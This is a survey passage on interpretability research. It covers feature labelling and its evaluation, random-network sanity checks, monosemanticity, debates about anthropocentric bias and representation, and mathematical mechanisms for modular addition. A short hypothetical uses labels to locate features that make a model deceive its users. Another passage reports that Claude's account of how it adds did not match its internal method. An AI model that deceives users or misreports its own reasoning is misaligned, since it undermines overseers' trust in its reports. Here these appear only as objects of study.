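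Zhang and Wang use a harder test. A model receives a label and three texts, one each from the low, middle and high part of the feature's activation range, and has to rank the texts by how strongly they activate the feature. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. Across more than 600 autoencoders, the model ranked the texts correctly about 62% of the time for the quarter of features that contribute most to total activation, and 64% of the time for the rest. The difference is small and two of the seven autoencoder designs didn't show it, but it suggests that the most heavily used features are not the easiest to label.

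To see which tests catch a specific error, they also compared the correct label for each of 80 artificial features with one that reversed high and middle activations. The ranking test scored the correct label higher in all 80 cases, while tests of whether the feature activates at all did so in at most 22. Labels can therefore score 0.84 on the second kind of test and still give little information about how strongly a feature activates.

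### Random networks and random directions

If labels describe what a network has learned, labels for an untrained network should score much worse. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters. They replaced the trained parameters with random numbers, trained sparse autoencoders on the activations, and had another model label the features and test the labels.

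In many settings, especially in the larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random networks. But labels did only about as well as chance when the researchers gave each token fresh random noise as its input, so that the same word never had the same input twice.

The labels for random networks can be correct. A random network still produces a consistent pattern of activations for the word "cat", which an autoencoder can find and a labeller can call "the word cat". Features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, whereas those in trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The score did not measure this effect of training. A high score can therefore show that a label fits an activation pattern without showing that the network learned the pattern or uses it.

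Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead left the language model unchanged and restricted the autoencoder. In some versions, they fixed its directions at random values or kept them close to random starting points. The restricted autoencoders got label scores of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. They also did about as well at changing specific facts in the model's output, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.72 for normal ones.

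These results are less damning because one of the most successful versions was not fully random. Training could move each direction until its cosine similarity with its starting point fell to 0.8. A direction could therefore still turn a long way towards a feature, reaching a cosine similarity of up to 0.6 with one at right angles to its starting point. Even so, an evaluation whose scores barely change under this restriction is a weak test of whether an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

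Artificial data allows a more direct test because the features are known in advance. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 features, some much more common than others, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on the activations. All four reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

### What the missing variance may contain

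On the real language model, the normal autoencoders reproduced about 85% of the variance, so even perfect labels for all their features would leave about 15% undescribed. The rest could be noise, but a small share of the variance can strongly affect what a network does.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two properties of its input. The easy property could be computed from a weighted sum of the inputs. The hard one required a more complicated combination, like the one needed to tell whether exactly one of two switches is on. The network reported both correctly on every new example, but in its last hidden layer the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%.

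An analysis that missed the hard property completely would lose only about 5 percentage points of explained variance, even though that property determines half of the network's answers. Comparisons between networks can go wrong in the same way. A network trained on both properties looked very similar to one trained only on the easy property, and very different from one trained only on the hard property.

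The gap exists partly because networks learn easy properties first, and it narrowed when the researchers trained the network on the hard property first. A network can also compute a hard property in several ways, which can spread the property's variance over more directions. "Easy" here means easy to compute, not familiar to people. But if unfamiliar properties are often hard to compute, standard analyses will tend to miss them before anybody tries to write a label.

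### Labels that fit a direction with no effect

Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, found features that closely matched their labels but seemed to have no effect on the model's output. They trained small language models on artificial languages, including a simple fragment of English. An autoencoder found a feature that activated only on adjectives. If the model used this feature, changing it should have altered which kind of word came next. The researchers set it to values from strongly negative to strongly positive and saw essentially no change in the mix of parts of speech or in how many sentences were grammatical.

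The same thing happened in a language of arithmetic expressions. One feature activated when a sequence needed exactly one more expression to be complete, so increasing its activation should have made the model stop after one more expression. When a sequence needed eight more, the model produced eight regardless of the feature's value.

More than 99% of the sequences these models wrote were valid, so the models must somehow track what is still missing. The feature may be a by-product of this tracking, or other directions may carry the same information and compensate when the feature changes. The label "one expression left" correctly describes when the feature is active, but not what the model does with it. Menon and colleagues also tried a training method that encourages an autoencoder to find features with causal effects, and it often found them.

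Real language models show a similar gap. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports that even GPT-4's most confident labels for GPT-2 XL neurons had high error rates, and that the labelled neurons had little causal effect. Zhang and Wang describe two features with different labels, one that activated on "the" and another that activated on possessives such as "whose". The two were rarely active together, but adding either direction to the model's activations changed the output in almost the same way. A catalogue based on inputs would list them as two concepts, though they may function as one in later layers.

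In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that a label's success in predicting activations on new text is evidence only of an association. They compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though one is magnetised, and only a magnet reveals the difference. An intervention can likewise reveal what reading activations cannot, but one successful intervention does not prove that no other label fits.

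### Five ways to count as having one meaning

Researchers call a unit monosemantic if it has a single meaning, but their tests for this can give different results. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) notes that some scores measure how similar the activating inputs are, while others measure how well a system can still recognise a concept after the unit is removed. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) identifies five criteria in current use and argues that they are not equivalent.

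A hypothetical example shows the difference between what activates a unit and what the unit does. Suppose a language model has a unit that activates on telegrams, messages from impatient users, the last lines of limericks, and the final items of lists. Whenever it is active, later layers end the sentence sooner. If a researcher sets its activation to zero, sentences in all four kinds of text become about six words longer and nothing else changes.

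| Criterion | Does the unit pass? |
|---|---|
| It activates on a coherent set of inputs | No, the four kinds of text look unrelated |
| It reliably detects a particular concept | No, "limerick" or "list" covers only some of its inputs |
| A short description captures its behaviour | Yes if the description can mention the output, otherwise probably not |
| It has a single causal role | Yes, it shortens sentences |
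| Splitting it into smaller parts gains nothing | Yes, if the question is how the model ends sentences |

A label written from the unit's strongest inputs would score badly, and a researcher would probably call the unit polysemantic, but *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* would count it as monosemantic. The paper's definition requires only that the unit correspond to one variable that matters causally in the model's computation, and that dividing the unit further not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. It treats the other criteria as inconclusive evidence or as qualities that make a unit easier for people to understand. Menon's adjective feature, by contrast, has coherent inputs and a short label but no visible causal role.

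This account removes semantic coherence from the definition, as critics of human-centred scoring want, but somebody still has to choose the level of detail. If the question were how the model recognises limericks, splitting the invented unit into four parts would help, and it would no longer count as monosemantic. A claim of monosemanticity is therefore incomplete until the researcher states the question. This dependence on the question is not a flaw in itself, since biologists also choose between describing organs and describing cells.

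### Complete lists and useful ones

Some researchers hope to list all the features in a model and check whether any are dangerous. This plan relies on the strong feature hypothesis, the idea that a network represents everything it computes with as a direction of its own and that people can understand each direction by itself. There is a lot of evidence for the weaker claim that many properties have their own directions, but the strong hypothesis doesn't follow from that claim.

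A program often needs intermediate quantities that correspond to nothing in its input or output. A counter of how many times a step has run is essential to the program, but a list of the texts on which it is high would mean nothing to a reader. A longer list of features can also hide structure. If a model represents three colours and three shapes separately, six directions describe it fully, but a large autoencoder might learn nine, one for each coloured shape. All nine would have good labels, but the list would obscure how the model combines colour with shape.

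A system may also act on information that it doesn't represent in any one place. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because a long search through possible continuations favours it. The program must represent that choice somewhere, but it may have no direction that represents the reason.

These arguments count against treating a catalogue of labels as a full account of a model, but much less against using labels as summaries. Nobody can read the activations of 307,200 neurons, and a short description with a known error rate at least helps researchers decide where to look. Joshi and colleagues discuss a pragmatic school of interpretability that judges methods by measurable success at a task, whether or not they reveal how the model works. They reply that success on one set of tests does not show when a method will stop working, which is a good reason to follow a label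 with an intervention.

Suppose an autoencoder has 65,000 features, of which 20 affect whether a model deceives its users. The labels of 100 features mention deception, and these include 15 of the 20. Most of these labels are wrong about what the features do, but they let a researcher find those 15 with 100 interventions instead of 65,000. Disabling those 15 would not show that the model is safe, because the other five, whose labels don't mention deception, would still be active.

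## The philosophical charge of anthropocentric bias, 2021 to 2026

Psychologists who compare animals with people have worried for more than a century about how to do so fairly. In 2013 Buckner introduced the term "anthropofabulation" for defining a mental ability by its human form while also exaggerating how well people perform. For instance, some experimenters tested children on a caregiver's lap and chimpanzees behind Plexiglas with strangers, then compared the results as if the conditions had been equal.

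Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, argues that critics of neural networks repeat this mistake. They object that networks need too much data, are fooled by adversarial examples, exploit flaws in their reward signals and are hard to interpret, but they rarely ask how people would fare by the same standards. Buckner suggests, for instance, that an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes should be counted as learning from tens of thousands of examples, not the single one it seems to need, because each view of the toy and each replay in the brain during sleep should count.

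The objection about interpretation is the most relevant to labels. Google researchers generated images that strongly activate parts of an image classifier and got chimeras such as "pig-snails" and "camel-birds". These made the network look alien, but neuroscientists got equally odd images when they applied a similar method to single neurons in a live monkey. People can't introspect on what would maximally activate one neuron in their own visual cortex, so comparing a network's units with people's conscious concepts is unfair.

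People are also unreliable about their own reasons. In "choice blindness" experiments, subjects pick one option, receive another, and readily explain why they chose the one they received. In another study, a program explained a network's moves in the video game Frogger, and users preferred explanations modelled on human commentary to ones closer to the real cause. Buckner therefore separates what caused a decision from what would justify it, and warns against expecting one method to provide both.

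Buckner's argument only partly helps the critics of human labels. Buckner wants to show that networks may be more like us than we think, once we stop flattering ourselves, whereas the critics usually suspect that networks are less like us. If a monkey's neurons also produce chimeras, a strange image is poor evidence that a network has strange categories, and equally poor evidence that the unit behind the image is meaningless.

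### Two ways to overlook a competence

Millière and Rathkopf apply the same concern to language models. They call a pattern of reasoning biased if it lacks adequate justification, so biased reasoning can still reach a true conclusion. They also distinguish performance, how well a system meets some standard of success, from competence, its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student may fail a test because of nerves despite knowing the material, or pass by cheating without knowing it.

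Their first kind of anthropocentric bias, "auxiliary oversight", is to assume that a failure always shows a lack of competence, when an auxiliary factor may have caused it. For example, researchers can ask a model which is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or they can compare the probabilities it assigns to each sentence. Models often do better when researchers compare probabilities, because the question also requires an explicit judgement about grammar. In another case, people had outperformed language models on sentences with nested clauses, but the people had received training and feedback. Once the models got a few examples in the prompt, they did as well as people or better.

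The other kind, "mechanistic chauvinism", is dismissing a system's success because the system used a method that people don't. Suppose one network has memorised a huge table of sums, and another has learned a general method of addition that no person uses. The first network isn't competent at addition, because it fails on sums outside its table, but the second is competent even though its method is odd.

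### From competence to representation

Both errors have counterparts in the study of representations. A unit's label may fail because the labeller saw only ten examples or had to be brief, so concluding that the unit represents nothing would be auxiliary oversight. And if a direction reliably predicts and controls a network's output, dismissing it because the inputs that activate it look unrelated would be a kind of chauvinism.

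But much of the argument about competence doesn't carry over to representation. We can check whether a network adds correctly without knowing how it does so, because we already know the right answers, but we have no such answers for what a unit represents. A network could also add in an unfamiliar way while representing ordinary digits, so an unfamiliar method needn't involve unfamiliar categories. And although the mechanism doesn't matter to whether a network can add, a claim about what the network represents while adding is partly a claim about the mechanism.

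Critics of human labels therefore need a separate argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A pattern in a network represents a property if it carries information about the property and the network uses that information. It makes no difference whether people have a concept of the property.
2. Training rewards good outputs, whether or not the network reaches them through human concepts.
3. So a network may represent properties that people have no concept of.
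4. Inputs that share such a property will often look unrelated to a person.
5. Researchers often use semantic coherence to decide whether a unit represents anything.
6. So these researchers may reject real representations, and their test is biased unless they have separate evidence that it is reliable.

The conclusion doesn't require any network to have such representations, because a test can be unjustified even if it happens to give the right results. But defenders could justify semantic coherence as a test for a particular kind of model by showing that nearly all the features in that kind of model match human concepts.

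### What makes a pattern a representation

Even if representing a property doesn't depend on people having a concept of it, it requires more than carrying information about the property. As *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes, tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but information of this kind is everywhere in nature and requires no system that represents anything.

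In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turns three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science into tests. To represent a property, a pattern of activations must carry information about it, the network must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. In one of her invented examples, the language model BERT has learned to judge whether sentences are grammatical, but wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suspects that it has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb.

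To test for information, the researcher trains a probe to read a word's part of speech from the activations, then tries it on new sentences. The amount of information is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here Z is the part of speech, h is the activations, and H measures uncertainty in bits. If a word is equally likely to be a noun or a verb, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe that assigns 90% probability to each guess, and is right 90% of the time, leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the activations carry at least 0.53 bits about the part of speech.

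To test whether BERT uses part-of-speech information, the researcher changes the activations so that probes become less certain about the part of speech, while changing other information as little as possible. If BERT uses the information, its judgements should get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% as the next word after "the man with the children". If it uses information about singular and plural, removing that information might bring both to 50%. If it switches to "was" instead, the researcher has probably disturbed something else.

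To test for misrepresentation, the researcher changes the activations for "waltzes" so that probes read it as a noun. If BERT then assigns a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same three conditions to a small network that compares facial expressions. In that network, too, an internal value that wrongly marks two inputs as the same may help explain a wrong output.

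None of the three conditions refers to a human concept, but testing them still depends on people, who have to supply the correct labels for the probe and know what change in the output to expect. A formula or a measuring instrument could supply the labels, but the condition on misrepresentation raises a deeper problem. Suppose the direction in BERT tracks some class of words that grammarians don't recognise. If we define this class as whichever words have high values along the direction, the direction can never be wrong about it, so it fails the condition.

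Critics who speak of machine concepts must therefore identify them by more than which inputs activate a unit. One option is to identify them by the unit's function. If the direction's function is to mark words that can complete a verb like "danced", a low value for "waltzes" is an error, and raising the value should correct BERT's output. The class doesn't need to have had a name beforehand, but someone has to work out what the function is.

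Harding describes the conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, and they leave some questions open. If two properties always occur together in the training data and no intervention can separate them, there may be no fact about which one the pattern represents. She also expects that some of the properties researchers need to hold constant will be "alien", at least at first glance.

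Other philosophers dispute these conditions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about what a model represents less general. It also denies that misrepresentation should be a condition. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* sets a stricter condition on use by requiring a system's operations to be sensitive to what a state is about, not just to its place in a statistical pattern. These disagreements affect how many representations a network counts as having, but none of the proposed conditions requires human vocabulary.

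### Do networks learn human concepts?

Many researchers have assumed, roughly, that neural networks need human concepts to produce good outputs, even if training rewards only the outputs. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben divides this assumption into three claims and reaches a different verdict on each.

Freiesleben finds strong evidence that networks perform well, although theory doesn't yet explain why. The evidence that they learn human concepts is mixed. Engineers can reuse parts of a trained network for a new task with little extra data, so its patterns must generalise beyond its first dataset, but they need not be human concepts. Concept activation vectors give more direct evidence, for instance that a classifier relies on red to recognise fire engines, but the method tests only concepts that a person supplies. Adversarial examples suggest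 that networks also use patterns that people don't. He concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones.

The claim that single units store these concepts has the least support. Freiesleben holds that a unit represents a concept only if it activates on instances of the concept and plays the concept's role in the network's predictions. Even the best-matching units shown in the Network Dissection paper overlap with their concepts by no more than 30%. In one network, as many as 37 units match "airplane", and he expects that removing all of them would do little harm, because removing single units usually does little. This inference is weak. If all 37 units do the same job, removing one can do little harm because the other 36 still do it, but removing all of them could do much more.

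*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) lists eight misconceptions in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems' decisions understandable. One is that networks accidentally learn human concepts. Freiesleben and König point out that some training methods discourage a network from relying on single units, and they report that disabling a unit that seems to represent wings in a bird classifier makes little or no difference to its predictions. They add that people share concepts partly because they have to communicate and handle many different tasks, neither of which a simple image classifier does.

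The points about training methods and the wing unit concern where a network stores a concept, and even a very human concept can be spread across many units. Only the argument about communication and varied tasks addresses which concepts a network learns. It is fairly persuasive for image classifiers, but much less so for language models, which handle many tasks and learn to predict text that people wrote to communicate.

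### Grouping features by hand

Human categories can enter an analysis even after an automatic method has found the features. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, examine an Anthropic study of its language model Claude 3.5. One of the study's prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Anthropic's researchers used a method related to sparse autoencoders to find the active features and traced how these affect one another. They found signs that the model gets from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas to Austin.

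The method often splits what looks like one concept into several features, so the researchers grouped features by hand into "supernodes", with names such as "capital" and "say a capital". Pafla and colleagues call this grouping "ontological scaffolding", because people supply the categories and boundaries that make the diagram readable. Drawing on the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, they warn that researchers may impose their own categories on a system and then mistake them for a discovery. They add that the method gave interpretable diagrams for only about 35% of prompts.

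Ten features can be sorted into groups in 115,975 ways, and a researcher looking for "Texas" will tend to notice the groupings that contain it. But the Anthropic researchers also tested their groups by intervening on the features. If suppressing the "Texas" group stops the model from answering "Austin", the group matters to the answer, whoever assembled it. As with labels, though, other groupings might pass the same test.

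Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct way to divide up a network. When a larger autoencoder splits one feature into several, researchers often take this as a sign that they haven't yet found the true features. Williams and colleagues suggest judging each division by how well it supports prediction, intervention and causal understanding, which may vary with the researcher's purpose. If they are right, grouping features by hand is not a distortion in itself, and critics can't assume that a network has one set of categories that human labels either match or miss.

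### Are explanations only for people?

One could reply to the whole argument that explanations are for people, so a category that nobody understands explains nothing. Pafla and colleagues hold a version of this view, on which a system is explainable to the extent that people can check, predict and correct what it does. They imagine a clinic that decides which patients with chest pain need to see a heart specialist the same day:

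score = 1 (abnormal heart trace) + 1 (raised troponin) + 0.5 (over 65) − 1 (clear non-cardiac cause)

A patient with a score of at least 2 sees the specialist. A 70-year-old with an abnormal heart trace scores 1.5, which rises to 2.5 if a blood test shows raised troponin, a sign of heart damage. Staff can see exactly what would change the decision. A chatbot that replaces the score gives fluent reasons, but nobody can tell what would change its recommendation.

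This is a good account of what makes an explanation useful. But the score is clear because people built it from their own categories. Nobody chose the categories inside a trained network, so a description of it in the clinic's terms could be just as clear but false. Freiesleben and König warn that methods tailored to human intuition may offer good reasons for a decision instead of the actual ones. They also separate what counts as an explanation from which explanation suits a particular person, and say that only the second question requires studies with people. On this view, semantic coherence can help us choose between true descriptions of a unit, but it can't show that a description is true.

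Accepting this means accepting that the accurate description will sometimes be useless to the doctor, unless, as some researchers conjecture, people can understand every algorithm that networks learn. Freiesleben and König think that an explanation method should serve at least one practical purpose, and a description that nobody can understand may still serve one. For instance, engineers could monitor a direction that predicts errors without knowing what it represents.

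Researchers can also use talk of alien categories to excuse poor analysis. A researcher who can't label a unit may have overlooked a familiar category or may be looking at noise, but it sounds more interesting to say that the network has its own concept. The debate over adversarial examples provides a precedent, because people could often predict the labels that networks gave to nonsense images. Buckner argues that these images had seemed alien partly because networks had to choose a label from a list, while people could say that an image looked like nothing.

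Critics can also fall into the opposite bias. Saying that a network has "its own concepts" credits it with concepts, which is anthropomorphic if the only evidence is that human labels fit badly. Millière and Rathkopf warn that countering one bias with another won't make researchers impartial, and they propose treating each case as an empirical question. Suppose one researcher says that a unit represents sarcasm, and another says that it represents a machine concept that merely overlaps with sarcasm. Each should be able to point to sentences for which the two claims predict different activations. If the second researcher can't, their only objection to the label "sarcasm" is that another category might fit better, which is true of every label.

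## Mechanisms described in mathematics instead of everyday concepts, 2023 to 2025

Millière and Rathkopf imagined a network that adds by a general method no person uses. Nanda, Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered a real one in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The network adds two numbers modulo 113, keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. It turns the numbers into angles, and a few lines of trigonometry describe the method exactly.

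The network is a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind language models. Each number has a separate input, like each person in Hinton's family trees, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest. It got the unseen pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data, by which time it had learned a general method and not just a table of sums. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

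### Adding by angles

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts adding by turning a clock hand with adding on a slide rule, which lays one length after another. On a clock, three hours after ten is one, because the hand passes twelve and starts again. Addition modulo 7 works the same way on a clock with seven hours. Adding 3 and 5 turns the hand three steps and then five, which is a full turn plus one step, so the answer is 1.

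The network stores the cosine and sine of each number's angle and combines them with an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

A similar identity gives the sine. The network then scores every candidate answer c:

score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P)

Here P is the modulus, and the frequency k is how many times the numbers 0 to P − 1 wrap around the circle. The right answer makes the angle a whole number of turns, so it scores 1. The table shows the scores for 3 + 5 modulo 7.

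| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than 0 and 2. At the other two frequencies, different wrong answers come closest. Only the right answer scores 1 at all three, so adding the scores widens the gap to 3.5.

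Using several frequencies matters even more when the modulus is large. Modulo 113, with only k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. The trained network mainly used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we weight these equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later proved in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that each added frequency helps suppress wrong answers exponentially, and that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

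Researchers usually label a direction by looking for what the inputs with the highest values have in common, which would fail here. A direction that measures cos(2π · 42a/113) is highest when a is 0, 35, 78, 43 and 70. A researcher would see nothing in common among these numbers and would probably call the direction uninterpretable, although the formula gives its value for all 113 numbers.

### Interventions on the network

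Nanda and colleagues tested their account by changing the network and measuring its loss, which rises as the network gives the right answer less probability. The trained network's loss was 0.00000024, compared with 4.73 for guessing evenly among 113 answers.

Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was noise. Replacing the activations of 433 of the 512 hidden units with formulas made of sines and cosines raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Keeping only ten directions in the hidden layer, one sine and one cosine for each frequency, halved the loss. Removing those ten directions instead raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.

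The formula for the scores has far stronger evidence behind it than most labels do. It accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's outputs, compared with about 2% on average for GPT-4's neuron labels. But the network is tiny and does one task, and researchers can run it on every possible input.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59 and found that a small change in design can lead a network to use a different method. They called Nanda's method the clock. It requires multiplying a quantity computed from one number by a quantity computed from the other. A transformer can do this with attention, the part that sets how much information to take from each position in the input. In some of the networks, Zhong and colleagues held attention constant.

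Those networks seemed to average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 and the midpoint between 12 and 4 both lie in the direction of 2 from the centre. The midpoint between 6 and 10 lies towards 8, on the same line but on the other side of the centre. All three pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and every other pair with that sum also has its midpoint on this line. The network therefore only has to find which line the midpoint is on, like finding the right slice of a pizza.

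The pizza method has a blind spot. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The formula for the score shows this weakness:

score(c) = |cos(πk(a − b)/P)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P)

The second factor is the clock's score, and the first shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. If a network uses the pizza method, its score for the right answer should therefore depend on the difference between the two numbers, and in the constant-attention network it did. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variance in the scores and the clock formula for about 75%. Accuracy rose from 32.8% with one circle to 91.4% with three, because different pairs of numbers fall on opposite sides of each circle.

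Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention and saw a sharp change from pizza to clock. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that they had checked one step of the pizza method only by trying every input. Many networks fitted neither the pizza nor the clock description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test for circular arrangements. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the researchers left these arrangements for future work.

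The clock may be the wrong description even of the networks it was meant to describe. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong's team had published. They grouped the hidden units by frequency and examined the combined inputs to each group. These inputs should form a circle if the network has already added the angles, or fill a disc if it has averaged the points. The inputs filled a disc in both networks. After studying hundreds more networks, the researchers concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

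McCracken and colleagues describe both designs as versions of a single, more abstract method, in which each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates and the network outputs the candidate that appears in every set. Similarly, a number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 can only be 10.

Whether the two designs count as one method or two depends partly on how detailed the description is, since their outputs differ in the way Zhong and colleagues measured. But the claim that a network adds angles before its hidden layer is specific enough to be false. Nanda's interventions could easily miss such an error because they mainly tested the frequencies and the final scores, which are very similar in both designs.

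### Circles, helices and curves in language models

Language models also arrange some concepts along circles. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Interventions showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday. A circle spans two dimensions, so no single direction can represent it.

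The same paper also found signs of a continuous notion of time, so the arc between the neighbouring points for Tuesday and Wednesday might stand for Tuesday evening. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and found evidence against it. When they moved an early activation around the circle in equal steps, later activations barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days, as if the model had seven separate states. Adding a clock time to a sentence shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Adding "very rainy", which has nothing to do with time, caused shifts of similar size to adding a clock time.

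Gupta and colleagues also gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation for "Wednesday" along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted, but moving it off the circle changed the prediction by one or two hours. The seven points do lie in a circle, but the researchers drew the smooth curve between them.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a generalised helix, which combines circles with a steady rise. A circle alone can't represent ordinary numbers because they don't start again after 112, as numbers modulo 113 do. On a simple helix that turns once every ten numbers, 27 and 37 are at the same angle but different heights. The angle gives the last digit and the height gives the rough size. They propose that the models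 add by combining two helices with the clock method, and report interventions that support this.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the study with the Dallas prompt, describes a similar division between size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model follows two paths at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other computes the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active on text that doesn't look like arithmetic, including a journal citation where the volume number and the year the journal began determine the year of publication.

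When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it said it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, then added the tens. They saw no sign of this schoolbook method inside the model. They suggest that it learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to find its own way to add. Taking Claude's explanation as evidence of how it adds would be an anthropomorphic error. Still, the actual method isn't very foreign, since "about 92" and "ends in 5" are everyday descriptions and only the way the model combines them is unusual.

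In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Anthropic's researchers studied how the same model decides where to break a line in text of fixed width. The model receives tokens, not single letters, so it has to track how many characters are in the line so far. It represents this count as a position along a curve that bends through a few dimensions. Parts of the attention mechanism rotate the curve to compare the count with the line width and estimate the room left. The model then compares that estimate with the length of the next word. The researchers used interventions to check this account and also found character sequences that disrupt the count. The number of characters so far is an ordinary concept, but someone reading a list of the texts that activate one stretch of the curve would recognize it only if they thought of counting.

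### Two formulas for the same network

Addition modulo 113 is an example of what mathematicians call a group, a set of operations in which doing two in a row always has the same effect as a single operation in the set, and every operation can be undone. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards also form a group. Two teams trained the same kind of small network to predict the result of one shuffle followed by another, and reached different conclusions about how the network did this.

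Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network turns each shuffle into a matrix, a square table of numbers, and multiplies the matrices. It scores each candidate c for the result of combining a and b by

score(c) = tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹))

where ρ gives the matrix for a shuffle, c⁻¹ undoes c, and tr adds up the numbers on the diagonal. The score is highest when c⁻¹ exactly undoes the combined shuffle. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the formula becomes twice Nanda's cosine, so one elegant account seemed to cover both tasks.

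The evidence looked strong. Two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's outputs. Replacing the relevant hidden activations with the matrix entries for the combined shuffle reduced the loss by 70%. Removing the directions for the more important set raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and found almost no sign of matrix multiplication. They concluded that the units check which set each shuffle belongs to. Suppose the question is whether the card in position 1 ends up in position 5. The first shuffle moves that card to some position, and the second moves the card in some position to position 5. If these are the same position, the answer is yes. A unit can test this by adding two values:

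| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if the first shuffle moves the card here | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Value if the second shuffle takes a card from here to position 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The sum is zero only when the positions match. The unit outputs positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero, so a positive output means the card does not end up in position 5. A second unit with the signs reversed covers the negative sums. With units for enough combinations of start and end positions, the network can find the right shuffle by ruling out the others.

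Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on shuffles of five and 100 on shuffles of six. More than 99% of the units fitted such sets to some degree, most of them almost perfectly. They also explain why the matrix formula had done so well. Counting how many sets two shuffles share gives scores that correlate with the formula's. Their account, unlike the matrix account, predicted that letting units output the size of a sum regardless of its sign should help, because replacing negative sums with zero discards information. This change did reduce the loss, even though the network had never trained that way.

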